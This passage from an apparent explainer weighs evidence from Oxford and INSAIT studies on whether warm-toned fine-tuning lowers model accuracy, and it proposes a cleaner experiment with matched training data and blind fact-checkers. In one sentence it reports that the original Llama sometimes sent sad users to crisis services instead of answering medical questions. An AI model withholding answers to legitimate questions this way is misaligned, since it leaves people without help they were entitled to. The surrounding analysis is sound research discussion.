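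The claim that sadness makes warm models especially unreliable has less support. The INSAIT team added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to 1,664 questions, and the warm models' scores generally did not fall more than the originals'. In medical reasoning, sadness lowered the original Llama's score by 14 points and the warm version's by 5. The original sometimes referred the user to crisis services instead of answering. These warm models were trained on the better-matched data, and the medical test had only 100 questions, so the result weakens the Oxford finding but does not overturn it.

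The evidence on whether warmth itself lowers accuracy depends more on the control than on the judge. The cold control suggests that warmth does lower accuracy, but the neutral control suggests that the training data can lower it just as much without warmth. The INSAIT paper goes too far in naming the shift in training data, rather than warmth, as the root cause. In two of its three models, the warm version scored 4 points below the neutral one on TriviaQA, and prompts alone caused some large losses. With 500 questions, a 4-point difference could be chance, but the data can't rule out a real loss of that size.

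### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better experiment would train each model on neutral, warm and cold versions of the same replies, after people had checked that the versions matched in facts and length. It would use two sets of conversations, which could be ShareGPT and a set made up of the model's own answers. Neutral training on its own answers would change the model very little. The difference between the original model and the one trained on neutral replies would show the effect of the data, and the difference between the neutral and warm models would show the effect of tone.

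To measure how much of the gap in truthfulness scores came from the judge, the researchers would rewrite only the tone of finished answers and score them again. Since the facts would stay the same, the size of any change in the truthfulness score would show the judge's share. Fact-checkers would also need to mark a sample from every version without knowing which model wrote each answer.

The test would have to be larger than those so far. If about 30% of answers are wrong, an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference requires roughly 2,000 questions per version, though fewer may be enough if every version answers the same questions. Each version also needs several training runs, because two runs on identical data can differ by a few points. If the warm models still did worse than the neutral ones with both sets of conversations, and the fact-checkers confirmed it, the tone of the training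 replies would be the cause.
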